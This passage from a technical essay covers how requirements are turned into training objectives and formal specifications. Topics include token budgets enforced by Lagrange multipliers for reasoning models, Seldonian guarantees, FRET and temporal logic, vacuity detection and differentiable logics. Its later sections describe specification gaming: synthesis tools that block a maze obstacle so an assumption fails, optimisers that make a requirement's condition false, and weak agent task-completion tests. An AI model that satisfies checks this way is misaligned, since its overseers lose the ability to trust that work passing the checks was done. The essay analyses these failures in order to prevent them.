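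The weighted sum misses the middle system because a mixture of the extremes has better averages. Sending half of all queries to the fast system and half to the thorough one gives an average of 0.5 on both scores. The mixture would be better if only averages mattered, but half the users get worthless results and the other half wait too long. To prevent this, the owner has to apply the quality floor to every query, because a floor of 0.4 on *average* quality would allow a mixture that sends 60% of queries to the fast system.

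Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous version of the problem, which is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit such as 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. If an optimiser instead minimises cos x + c sin x, it goes to π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and to 0 for any c above 1, which gives the largest possible value of cos x. The two ends tie when c is 1. Weights can reach every good compromise if the problem is convex, but neural network training rarely is.

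### Weights that adjust until a limit is met

An owner who knows the limit but not the weight can let software find the weight during training. Such a weight is called a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose a model's answers may average at most B = 2,000 tokens. Training maximises

$$\text{accuracy}-\lambda\left(\frac{\text{average tokens}}{B}-1\right)$$

and after each batch of answers the software updates the multiplier:

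$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\left(\frac{\text{average tokens}}{B}-1\right)\right)$$

The step size η determines how quickly the weight λ changes. With η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, a batch that averages 3,000 tokens raises λ to 0.05. A second batch averaging 2,400 raises it to 0.07, and a third averaging 1,800 lowers it to 0.06. λ stops changing when the average equals the limit, or when λ reaches zero because the model stays under the limit without a penalty.

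*CLAUSE* (2025), which applies the method to several budgets at once, shows mathematically that, under standard conditions, the final multiplier equals the rate at which accuracy would rise if the budget were loosened slightly. If λ settles at 0.06 in the example, 100 more tokens per answer would add about 0.06 × 100/2,000 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. The owner can then decide whether that gain is worth the extra tokens, which is much easier than guessing the exchange rate in advance.

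Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, used this method to train DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small maths model. The plain version above quickly drove the model to extremely short answers, because whenever λ is positive, every token saved earns something, even in an answer far below the limit. They therefore charged each answer only for its excess over the budget:

$$r=\text{correct}-\lambda\,\max\left(\frac{\ell-B}{B},\,0\right)$$

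In the worked example, the 800-token answer and the 5-token guess are both within the 2,000-token budget, so neither is penalised, and reasoning scores 0.60 against 0.05 for guessing. A cap on λ prevents a short wrong answer from scoring higher than a long correct one. For example, if answers can be at most 4,000 tokens long, the longest is penalised by λ, so λ must be below 1.

Averaged over four maths tests, accuracy fell from 51.06% to 50.28% and answer length fell from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens, which is still over the budget. Answers averaged 1,556 tokens on the MATH test but 3,976 on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems. Training had enforced the budget on a different mix of questions, with a lower maximum answer length than the tests allowed.

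Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, instead minimised answer length while keeping accuracy above a floor. Their software replaces the gradually changing multiplier with a switch. If at least 80% of the model's recent answers to a question were correct, it lowers the token limit for that question; otherwise it restores the full 16,000. Accuracy therefore has strict priority until it reaches the floor. On five tests, average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2% while length fell from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens. Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from the model's training on 12,000 maths problems during the process. The final accuracy is well below 80% because the floor only controls when the software may shorten answers, and doesn't enable the model to solve problems that are too hard for it.

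The next table shows the results. Each study used its own tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful. All the models have fewer than 2 billion parameters.

| Training | Before | After |
|--|--|--|
| Charge of 0.005 per token (*Selective Latent Thinking*) | 53.9%, 78 tokens | 35.6%, 29 tokens |
| Brevity bonus, with a small penalty on wrong answers (Lee and colleagues) | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |
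| Brevity bonus for correct answers only, two runs (Lee and colleagues) | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens; 59.6%, 591 tokens |
| Token budget with a multiplier (Liu and colleagues) | 51.1%, 5,176 tokens | 50.3%, 2,462 tokens |
| Accuracy floor (Gao and colleagues) | 48.6%, 10,280 tokens | 56.2%, 3,537 tokens |

Limits did better than fixed weights here, but the results were less one-sided when Gao and colleagues compared methods on a single base model. A length penalty from the Kimi 1.5 project cut accuracy from 48.6% to 35.0%, whereas the Adaptive Length Penalty raised it to 53.4% with 3,979 tokens, close to the result of Gao and colleagues' own method. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) also noted that multipliers had done worse than simple penalties in image networks. Nor do multipliers automatically find the compromises that weighted sums miss. No value of λ selects the middle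 of the three systems above, so the multiplier would keep switching between the extremes. Ramirez and colleagues solved the cosine problem with a multiplier, but only after adding strong damping to its updates.

A shared budget can discourage excess token use without any weight or multiplier. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), a model answers several problems in a row under one token budget, and unfinished problems earn no reward. Extra reasoning on one problem is not penalised until it leaves too few tokens to answer another.

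Ramirez and colleagues' strongest argument for limits is that they help the people who have to check the system. Anyone can test "at most 200 ms", and raising the limit to 250 ms openly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a weight can relax it just as much but looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that weights suit negotiable goals.

### Limits that must hold with a stated probability

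A multiplier enforces a limit on the training data, and the system may still break the limit on new data. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, designed algorithms that control this risk. They named them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a system behaves unacceptably, and a small probability δ. The algorithm a, which turns data D into a system a(D), must satisfy

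$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

For the search service, g could be the share of late replies minus 0.05, with δ = 0.05 and quality as the goal to maximise. The user does not need to know which designs meet the limit. In one version, the user types g as an expression that combines constants, statistics such as the false positive rate, and operators such as division and absolute value. These expressions form a small declarative language that defines the limit exactly, but the user must still decide which limit is right.

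A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to pick a candidate that should score well and pass a safety test, and the other part only to run that test. The test calculates a cautious upper estimate of g, and the algorithm returns the candidate only if this estimate is zero or less. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

With Hoeffding's inequality, one of the standard tools for the test, a candidate for the search service passes if

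$$\text{late share}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}\le 0.05$$

where m is the number of held-out requests. If 3% of 1,000 requests are late, the left side is 6.9% and the algorithm returns no solution. If 3% of 10,000 are late, it is 4.2% and the candidate passes. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of outcomes between fixed bounds, which makes it very cautious. A t-test would put the upper estimate for the 1,000 requests at about 3.9% and accept the candidate, but it relies on an approximation. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

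"No Solution Found" is most useful when an existing system can stay in place. An algorithm can trivially avoid breaking a limit by always returning it, so designers also have to judge how often an algorithm returns something useful. These results count as successes under the guarantee. If an algorithm returned a system in only 10% of cases, half of those systems could break the limit without violating a δ of 5%.

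Thomas and colleagues compare limits with weights in a simulated hiring problem. A program predicts the ability of applicants from two groups, and the user wants the average error to differ by at most 0.1 between the groups. A Seldonian algorithm takes this limit directly as an input. With a weighted penalty, the user would have to set the weight to about 4.9, which the researchers found only by running many simulations with data a real user would not have.

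In another experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. The ordinary algorithm had a penalty for low blood sugar in its reward, yet it often returned treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it began to find improvements with between one and five months of data. However, its treatments often increased the time spent with high blood sugar, which the limit didn't cover. When the researchers set a limit on high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned no solution in any trial. They checked all 27 treatments it could have chosen, and each one either broke the new limit or made the main score worse.

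*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same test to language models. The method trains a candidate model on part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper bound on unsafe behaviour. It returns no model if the bound is too high.

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the test data, and the simplest versions also assume that the cases are independent. Thomas and colleagues list even slight changes in the distribution as an open problem. A search service that passes with requests from March may break its limit in April if a new phone app starts sending longer queries. The owner would then need to rerun the test with fresh requests and keep the old system ready in case the result is "No Solution Found".

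## Writing the requirement in a formal specification language

A user of a Seldonian algorithm can type in a limit on a share or an average, but those expressions cannot describe the order of events. The requirement "Every query gets a reply within 200 ms" depends on order because the reply has to come after the query. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for such statements. Engineers can write its formulas directly, or write restricted English that software translates into formulas.

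### Restricted English

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is a set of five sentence templates. With the template for events, "be fast" becomes "When a query arrives, the search service shall send a complete reply within 200 milliseconds". The template has slots for a trigger, a system and a response, but the writer fills them with ordinary English, which a person still has to interpret.

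NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) removes some of that freedom. Its language, FRETish, has a fixed grammar, and the tool translates each sentence into temporal logic. The search requirement becomes:

`whenever query_received SearchService shall within 200 milliseconds satisfy reply_sent`

*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes seven fields that a requirement can have. This one uses five: a condition, a component, the word "shall", a timing and a response. The other two are a probability and a scope, which can limit the requirement to a mode such as night-time maintenance.

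Small differences in wording change the meaning. "Whenever" applies the requirement at every moment when the condition is true, while "upon" applies it only when the condition changes from false to true. If queries arrive in two successive milliseconds, `query_received` stays true, so with "upon" the second query would not need a reply. If the writer leaves out the timing, it defaults to "eventually", which sets no deadline for the reply.

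Translation can also change the number of requirements. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated 146 English requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed into 117 distinct FRETish ones. One requirement about users who get in the robot's way contained three separate requirements, one of which was identical to a requirement that engineers had derived from a hazard at a different stage of dressing.

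Writing the logic by hand is harder than these examples suggest. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) repeats a well-known example in which a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. The rule is clear in English but needs an unwieldy formula. Specialists make mistakes too. When Mavridou and colleagues tested FRET's formulas on randomly generated models, they found that an early version of their own formula for requirements that apply during a mode imposed nothing if the mode never ended.

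### Building up the formula

Temporal logic adds a few operators to the usual "and", "not" and "if … then" (→). G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", and F≤200 means "within 200 time steps", which are milliseconds here. P≥0.99 means "with probability at least 0.99". The owner can build up the requirement one piece at a time:

| Formula | What the new piece changes | What the formula still permits |
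|--|--|--|
| G(query → F reply) | Rules out leaving a query unanswered forever | A reply next year |
| G(query → F≤200 reply) | Rules out late replies | A blank page |
| G(query → F≤200 correct) | Rules out services that send only blank pages or wrong results | A wrong page first, then the correct one |
| G(query → P≥0.99[F≤200 correct]) | Allows occasional failures | One failure in a hundred |

The first formula doesn't link each reply to its own query. If ten queries arrive and the service then sends one reply, the formula holds, because that reply follows all ten. To make the link, the owner needs a statement that begins "for every query *i*". Leong and Barbosa point out in *Translating Natural Language Requirements to Formal Specifications* that FRET has no such quantifiers, so the matching has to happen outside the formula, for example in the program that records the events.

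The third formula permits a service to send a blank page after 5 ms and the right results after 150 ms. The owner can prevent this with the "until" operator, U:

$$G\big(\text{query}\rightarrow(\neg\,\text{wrong}\ U^{\le 200}\ \text{correct})\big)$$

This requires the correct reply to arrive within 200 ms, with no wrong reply before it. FRET cannot express a time-limited "until" in a single sentence. Mavridou and colleagues collected 391 requirements, nearly all of them probabilistic, and could express 334 in FRETish. Most of the other 57 needed a time-limited "until" or a time window that does not start at zero.

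### "Always" is a claim about the worst case

The service from earlier sections answers 95% of requests in 50 ms and 5% in 1,000 ms. It breaks the second formula at its first slow request, and making the other 95% faster would not help. Even a service that is late only once in 100,000 requests has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of satisfying the formula over a million requests. A single late answer gets it the same verdict, "false", as a service that is late every time.

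A requirement about shares therefore needs the probability operator. The statement P≥p[…] is true at a given moment if the chance that the future satisfies the part in brackets is at least p. The manual for PRISM, a program that checks such formulas, gives the example `P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ]`, which means that the probability of more than five errors within the first 100 time units is below 0.1. For the search service, the full formula is:

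$$P_{\ge 1}\Big[\,G\big(\text{query}\rightarrow P_{\ge 0.99}[\,F^{\le 200}\ \text{correct}\,]\big)\Big]$$

FRET generates a formula of this form when the writer adds "with probability >= 0.99" before the timing. One aviation requirement in Mavridou and colleagues' paper has the same form. It requires a detector to pick up any runway intrusion within 10 time steps with probability above 0.9999.

The search formula is stricter than "99% of all queries get a correct reply within 200 ms", because the G outside the inner probability requires that probability in every situation the model distinguishes. Suppose a service answers every query on time except during a nightly maintenance job, when it answers none, and 0.5% of queries arrive during that job. The service succeeds on 99.5% of all queries but violates the formula every night.

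Whether the service satisfies the formula also depends on how the service is modelled. If 5% of queries are slow purely by chance, each query has a 95% chance of success, so the service satisfies the formula with a threshold of 0.95 but not 0.99. If the model instead records on arrival whether each query is hard, easy queries have a 100% chance of success and hard ones have 0%, so the service fails at both thresholds.

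Mavridou and colleagues considered placing the probability at the start of the sentence, where it would cover the whole requirement, but put it next to the timing to avoid two problems. For a busy search service, P≥0.99[G(…)] would be nearly impossible to satisfy, because it requires a 99% chance that no query ever fails. For rare events, such a formula would be far too easy to satisfy. If intrusions occur in 0.5% of landings and the detector misses all of them, 99.5% of landings still satisfy "if there is an intrusion, the detector notices it".

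### Contracts

A contract divides responsibility between a piece of software and whoever uses it. The precondition is what the user must ensure, and the postcondition is what the software must then deliver. In the Java Modeling Language, programmers write both as comments beside the code. A contract for the search service might be:

`//@ requires query != null && load <= 500;`
`//@ ensures \result.length == 10 && elapsedMs <= 200;`

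Here `load` and `elapsedMs` stand for measurements the program has to record. A proof tool could prove from the code that the service always returns ten results. It couldn't prove that the service meets the time limit without a model of the hardware, so the team would have to check the limit on the running service.

Writing a contract requires deciding whether a condition is a precondition or a postcondition, which is often unclear in English. Leong and Barbosa translated the sentence "The input arr should be sorted in descending order" and noted that it could be a postcondition of a program that sorts lists or a precondition of one that searches sorted lists. "Load shall not exceed 500 queries per second" is ambiguous in the same way, because it may be an assumption about users or a requirement that the service reject excess queries.

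If the load limit is a precondition, the specification requires nothing of the service once the load reaches 501 queries per second. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) give the example of a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the system could stop serving all of them without violating its specification. An owner who wants the search service to keep answering 500 queries per second under overload has to add that as a separate requirement.

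### What tools can do with a formula

Suppose the owner adds a requirement that the service send no replies during index updates, which start every hour and last one second. The two requirements are consistent, since both hold if nobody searches around an update. But they are not realisable, meaning that no service could guarantee both, because users decide when to search. A query that arrives 100 ms into an update needs a reply by 300 ms, but the service may not send one before 1,000 ms.

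Software can find such problems before anyone builds the system. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) uses a *counter-strategy*, a way for the environment to behave that defeats every possible system. In the example, the counter-strategy is to search 100 ms after each update starts. The paper's algorithm then proposes assumptions that would rule this out, such as "nobody searches during an update". Adding that assumption makes the specification realisable, but people will still search during updates. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that engineers may choose assumptions mainly to make a specification realisable instead of describing the real environment. The owner would do better to let the service answer from the old index until the new one is ready.

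Chakraborty and colleagues ran a realisability check on the dressing robot's requirements. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately in ambiguous or risky situations. Two others required it to communicate through more than one channel before confirming if the speech was incomplete or the room was noisy. In a noisy and ambiguous situation, the robot could not do both. The check also showed that many requirements lacked assumptions about the robot's starting state.

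Even if this check had found no conflicts, the requirements might still have been inconsistent. The team checked each category separately, so it could have missed conflicts between categories, and the checker crashed or ran out of time on some groups. The checker also ignores probabilities, which can produce false alarms. For example, "on time with probability at least 0.9" and "late with probability at least 0.05" are compatible, but without the probabilities they become "on time" and "late", which contradict each other.

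Given a model of the system and a formula, a program called a model checker can search the states the system can reach. If the formula fails, the checker usually returns a counterexample, such as "an update starts, a query arrives, 200 ms pass without a reply", which shows the engineers where to look. A single late reply does not refute a 99% requirement, so PRISM uses the model to calculate the probability of an on-time reply and compares it with 99%.

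Engineers can also turn a formula into a monitor, a small program that checks the real system as it runs. *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022) describes how FRET generates monitors for a framework called Copilot, as well as contracts that another tool checks during simulations. In *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), which applies the approach to robots, FRET passes on a version of each formula that refers only to the past, since a monitor has no data about the future. For the search service, that version would be "no query that arrived 200 ms ago is still waiting". Teams can use the same set of requirements in several of these ways, as *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports for four case studies that involved model checking, theorem proving and monitoring.

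A monitor can never report a violation of G(query → F reply), because the reply might still come. One late reply also does not show whether a 99% requirement is met, so the monitor has to count successes and failures and apply a statistical test, using the sample sizes given in an earlier section.

### Formulas that hold because nothing happens

A service that accepts no queries satisfies every formula in the table, because "if a query arrives" is never true. This is vacuous satisfaction. Beer and colleagues described a way to detect it in the late 1990s, and Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, extended it to a much larger class of formulas. For the 200 ms requirement, the steps are:

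1. Check G(query → F≤200 reply) on a model of the service. Suppose it holds.
2. Replace "F≤200 reply" with "false". The formula becomes G(query → false), which means that no query ever arrives.
3. Check the new formula. If it also holds, the original passed only because there were no queries.
4. If the new formula fails, the model checker returns a run in which a query arrives. The original formula holds on every run, so in this one the service answers the query on time. The engineers can read it as an example of the requirement at work.

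Kupferman and Vardi's version tests every part of the formula this way, including the condition. Replacing "query" with "true" gives G(F≤200 reply), which means the service replies at least every 200 ms, whether or not anyone has searched. A service that does this satisfies the original formula even if it ignores its users and sends out pages continuously. The table applies both tests to four services, assuming queries are sometimes more than 200 ms apart.

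| Service | Original formula | "F≤200 reply" replaced with "false" | "query" replaced with "true" | Vacuous? |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Accepts no queries | Holds | Holds | Fails | Yes |
| Sends pages continuously | Holds | Fails | Holds | Yes |
| Answers every query with a blank page | Holds | Fails | Fails | No |
| Answers every query properly | Holds | Fails | Fails | No |

The blank page passes the test because queries arrive and the service replies to them. The formula doesn't mention what the reply should contain, and the test cannot detect this omission because it only replaces parts already in the formula. A single query is also enough to satisfy the test, so it would not catch a service that accepts one query and rejects the next million.

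Current tools run the check automatically. Whenever a requirement passes, the tool in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) looks for a path that reaches the triggering condition. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), which verifies programs for industrial controllers, found 2 vacuous results among 207 properties. One concerned a fault state that the program never reached, and the other a second pump that never ran. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that engineers do not regard every vacuous result as a problem. A requirement for a backup pump may be worth keeping even if one version of the program never runs the pump.

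Researchers have also looked for vacuity in a specification before any system exists, as in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*. For example, if one requirement sets a time limit for image searches and another forbids the service from accepting them, the time limit can never apply.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial model checkers include vacuity checks as standard, but that nothing similar exists for the commands and test suites used to decide whether an AI agent has finished its task. It suggests automatically checking whether a test constrained anything.

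### Systems that break their own assumptions

Some software builds a system directly from a formula, a process called synthesis. The formula usually has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". The software can satisfy it by building a system that meets the guarantees or one that makes the assumptions fail. Bloem and colleagues compare the second case to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, then injures one.

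In their technical example, a system must grant every request at the next time step. The system may assume that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before getting a grant. If it never grants anything, the requester must either stop or repeat a request, and both break an assumption. The formula is then true even though the system has done nothing. A popular form of synthesis rules out this trick when grants must come at the next time step, but not when they must only come eventually.

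Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that synthesis tools regularly produce such systems. They gave one tool a six-cell maze in which a robot had to keep visiting two corners. The task included the assumption that a moving obstacle would keep visiting the other two corners, and so would always eventually get out of the way. In the tool's solution, the robot moves into one of the obstacle's corners, or into the middle passage, and stays there forever. The obstacle can then no longer complete its visits, so the assumption fails and the robot doesn't have to complete its own.

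Vacuity detection would catch this solution, because the formula still holds with the guarantees replaced by "false", but it would miss a system that blocks its surroundings in some runs and behaves properly in others. Majumdar and colleagues add the condition to synthesis that it must always remain *possible* for the surroundings to fulfil the assumptions that things will keep happening. In the maze, the robot then waits for the obstacle to pass and visits its corners. No formula about single runs can express this condition, because it also concerns what could happen next. Their algorithm has the same order of running time as the usual one.

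### The threshold and the missing requirement

FRET requires the writer to supply a number for "within", but it would accept 30 minutes as readily as 30 seconds, so someone still has to choose the numbers. For the dressing robot, "in a timely manner" became 30 seconds in one requirement and 5 time steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. Chakraborty and colleagues took these values from an expert who had run dressing experiments in a laboratory, and spent about ten hours with the expert on unclear requirements.

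A requirement can therefore be formally valid and still contain the wrong number. In Mavridou and colleagues' paper, the English version of one runway requirement specifies a probability "greater than 0.99%", while the formula has 0.9999. The grammar would also have accepted 0.0099, the literal value of 0.99%, but readers can tell that 0.9999 is intended because they know what a runway detector is for.

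A missing requirement is harder to notice. "Every query gets a reply within 200 ms" can be consistent, realisable and non-vacuous, yet a system that replies with a blank page still satisfies it. A realisability check looks for demands that no system can meet, so leaving out a requirement makes the check easier to pass. To find the gap, somebody has to work out the least a system could do and still comply, as described earlier.

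### What "correct" means in a formula

The formulas above contain words such as `query` and `correct`, which logicians call atomic propositions. Each is true or false at any moment, and the logic only specifies how they combine. If the owner renamed `correct` to `X17` throughout, every tool would return the same results.

Writing a requirement formally can still leave much of its meaning open. In FRETish, the dressing robot must satisfy `correct_dressing_performed` before `dressing_complete`. The formula gives the exact order but does not define correct dressing. Chakraborty and colleagues also had requirements for values to be "valid", "accurate", "correct" or "safe". Their expert explained that a correct value must also be valid and accurate, but FRET has no way to record that connection, so its checks treat the words as unrelated. Two other requirements were for the robot to listen for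 speech during its audio messages and to stop the message when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which covers only the stopping.

Engineers often cannot write a rule that defines the basic term in a requirement for a system with learned parts. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, examined 770 requirements from missions and industrial projects that use AI, along with examples from other sources. Many set a figure without defining the term, as in "robot shall correctly identify rocks with 80% accuracy". Others avoid the term. For a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi by recognising its position on the runway, one requirement limits how far the aircraft may stray from the centre line and must hold 95% of the time. Another forbids the aircraft to leave the runway and must always hold. Engineers can check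 both by measuring distances, without defining what a runway looks like in a camera image.

Another approach is to compare the system's output with the true value. In the aviation project that tested FRET's probabilities, the basic proposition was `q_hat = q`, meaning the system's estimate equals the true value. Engineers can evaluate this proposition in a simulation or on recorded data where they know `q`, but not during a flight when they have only the estimate.

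For a term like "pedestrian", the true value is usually a label that a person has attached to an image. Bastani (2021), in *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching*, builds a specification from such labels. A neural network gives each image a score, and the program reports a person if the score is high enough. The specification can take two forms:

$$\Pr(\text{labelled person}\Rightarrow\text{program reports person})\ge 0.95$$

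$$\Pr(\text{program reports person}\mid\text{labelled person})\ge 0.95$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 images contain a person and the program misses all 20. Under the first form, the other 980 images count as successes, so the program scores 98% and passes. Under the second, only the 20 count, so it scores 0%. The pass under the first form is a statistical counterpart of vacuous satisfaction, and it has the same cause as the misplaced probability in the runway example. The second form needs more data. By the earlier calculation, a 95% claim requires at least 59 relevant cases with no misses, which would take about 2,950 images if only 2% contain a person.

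Bastani's algorithm chooses the cut-off score from labelled examples. As with a Seldonian algorithm, the user also sets a small probability that the guarantee fails altogether. If a larger program applies the detector to a list of images, the algorithm divides the permitted error among the images. To be right about a whole list of up to ten images 95% of the time, the detector may miss at most 0.5% of the people.

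A program that reports a person in every image satisfies both forms. Bastani relies on this to ensure that some cut-off always meets the specification. The algorithm searches for one that also gives few false alarms.

Labels define "person" only as precisely as the labellers did. If they left people on posters unlabelled, a program that ignores those people will pass. Bastani's guarantee, like the Seldonian ones, covers only data from the same source as the examples.

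The owner of the search service must make the same choice for `correct`. It could mean that human raters judge most of the ten results relevant, or that at least eight match those of a slow, complete search. The second definition is much easier to check and can be applied to every logged query, but if the slow search ranks pages badly, a service that copies its mistakes will satisfy the formula.

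## Compiling a logical specification into a loss

Suppose the owner has settled what `correct` means and now has two limits: a latency of at most 200 ms, and an accuracy (the share of queries the service answers correctly) of at least 0.95. With ∧ for "and", the requirement is

$$(\text{latency}\le 200)\ \wedge\ (\text{accuracy}\ge 0.95)$$

A design with a latency of 150 ms and an accuracy of 0.90 makes this formula false, and so does one with a latency of five seconds and an accuracy of zero. The formula does not rank the two, and it gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

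The remedy is a surrogate loss, as it was for the share of late replies, but writing one by hand for every requirement is slow and error-prone. A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns each comparison and each logical word ("and", "or", "not") into a function with a usable slope, so software can translate a whole formula piece by piece. Most work on these logics concerns neural networks. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) notes that conventionally trained networks rarely satisfy the logical conditions people want to verify, so it makes sense to train for those conditions before verifying them.

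### From comparisons to one number

Each comparison becomes a signed distance from its limit. A positive distance means that the design misses the limit, and a negative one that it has room to spare, so lower means truer. Milliseconds and shares have different units, so somebody also has to bring them to a similar size, here by dividing the latency by 200:

$$\frac{150-200}{200}=-0.25,\qquad 0.95-0.90=0.05$$

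The table compares four ways for "and" to combine −0.25 and 0.05 into one number. The last column shows how the slope divides between the two conditions, and so how strongly each one influences the optimiser.

| Rule for "and" | Result | Latency's and accuracy's share of the slope |
|--|--|--|
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0% and 100% |
| Sum | −0.20 | 50% and 50% |
| Sum, counting negative distances as 0 | 0.05 | 0% and 100% |
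| Smooth maximum with hardness 5 | 0.09 | 18% and 82% |

The plain sum gets the verdict wrong, because spare speed makes up for missing accuracy. The maximum gets it right but depends only on the worst condition. The smooth maximum is a compromise:

$$\frac{1}{p}\ln\left(e^{pa}+e^{pb}\right)$$

Here a and b are the two distances, and the hardness p controls how closely the result matches the true maximum. At p = 50 the result is 0.05, but latency's share of the slope drops below one millionth.

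The smooth maximum always lies above the true one, by up to (ln 2)/p, which is 0.14 at p = 5. If a design meets both limits with distances of −0.05, the result is

$$-0.05+\frac{\ln 2}{5}\approx 0.09$$

This is a false alarm, and it is almost the same loss as that of the design that misses its accuracy limit by five points, so the loss can't be used to distinguish the two designs. At a hardness of 20, their losses are clearly different, at about −0.02 and 0.05. A smooth minimum, the usual rule for "or", errs in the opposite direction. Two conditions that both fail by 0.05 get a negative loss, −0.09, at p = 5, so "A or B" appears to hold when neither does. The smooth versions are therefore suitable for training, but the final check needs the exact maximum and minimum.

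### The weight hidden in the units

The choice to divide by 200 makes 2 ms count as much as one percentage point of accuracy. If a design takes 210 ms and has an accuracy of 0.90, both distances are 0.05, so the smooth maximum divides the slope equally between latency and accuracy. If the owner had divided by 20 instead, perhaps because anything over 220 ms is intolerable, the latency distance would be 0.5 and latency would get 90% of the slope.

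The formula is the same in both cases, and the same designs satisfy it. The divisor matters only when a design misses a limit or the optimiser has to trade one quality against the other. Like the weights in a weighted sum, it sets how much a change in one quality counts against a change in the other, and the logical notation has no place for it.

*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) lists scale invariance as a desirable property of "and", meaning that multiplying every distance by the same number should multiply the result by that number. This property covers the case where all distances are rescaled together, but it doesn't help to choose the ratio between milliseconds and accuracy. The smooth maximum isn't scale-invariant, and multiplying every distance by ten changes its slopes as much as raising the hardness from 5 to 50.

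### Three sets of rules

DL2 (short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics) dates from 2019. In DL2, 0 means true and any positive number means false, and larger numbers mean worse violations. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives the main rules:

$$[x\le y]=\max(x-y,\,0),\qquad [A\wedge B]=[A]+[B],\qquad [A\vee B]=[A]\cdot[B]$$

The product works for "or" because it is zero whenever either part is zero. DL2 has no general rule for "not", so the software pushes "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison. For example, "not (latency ≤ 200)" becomes "latency > 200". "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B".

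That last rule can let the optimiser lower the loss by making the condition false instead of meeting the requirement. Suppose each server must answer within 200 ms if its load is at most 500 queries per second. At a load of 450 and a latency of 250 ms, the load is 10% below its limit and the latency is 25% above its limit, so the loss is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The optimiser can lower it by speeding up the server, or by sending the server more queries until the latency limit no longer applies. The previous section described synthesis tools that avoided meeting their requirements in the same way. This cannot happen if the condition concerns something outside the optimiser's control, such as the input to a neural network.

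Fuzzy logics are much older. They give each statement a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). In Gödel logic, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, the rules are:

$$[A\wedge B]=\min([A],[B]),\qquad [A\vee B]=\max([A],[B])$$

"If A then B" has the value 1 when B is at least as true as A, and otherwise has the value of B. The loss is 1 minus the final value. Product logic, another fuzzy logic, computes "and" by multiplying the two degrees of truth.

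Distances don't naturally fit between 0 and 1. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, give x ≤ y a value that, for positive numbers, is 1 if the comparison holds and 1 − (x − y)/(x + y) if it narrowly fails. In the worked example, latency gets 1 and accuracy gets 1 − 0.05/1.85, or about 0.97, so both Gödel and product logic give 0.97 for the pair. The rule doesn't require anyone to divide by 200, but it still sets an exchange rate. Close to the limits, one point of accuracy counts as much as about 2.1 ms of latency.

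Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) uses the whole number line, with lower meaning truer. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, define its main rules as

$$[A\wedge B]=\frac{1}{p}\ln\left(e^{p[A]}+e^{p[B]}\right),\qquad [A\vee B]=-\frac{1}{p}\ln\left(e^{-p[A]}+e^{-p[B]}\right)$$

QLL translates "not A" as −[A] and x ≤ y as x − y. It uses operations already common in machine learning because a training loss adds the logical part to an ordinary loss, and the two should be the same kind of quantity. QLL also has a second "and", which combines independent statements by adding them, but the experiments below use the smooth maximum.

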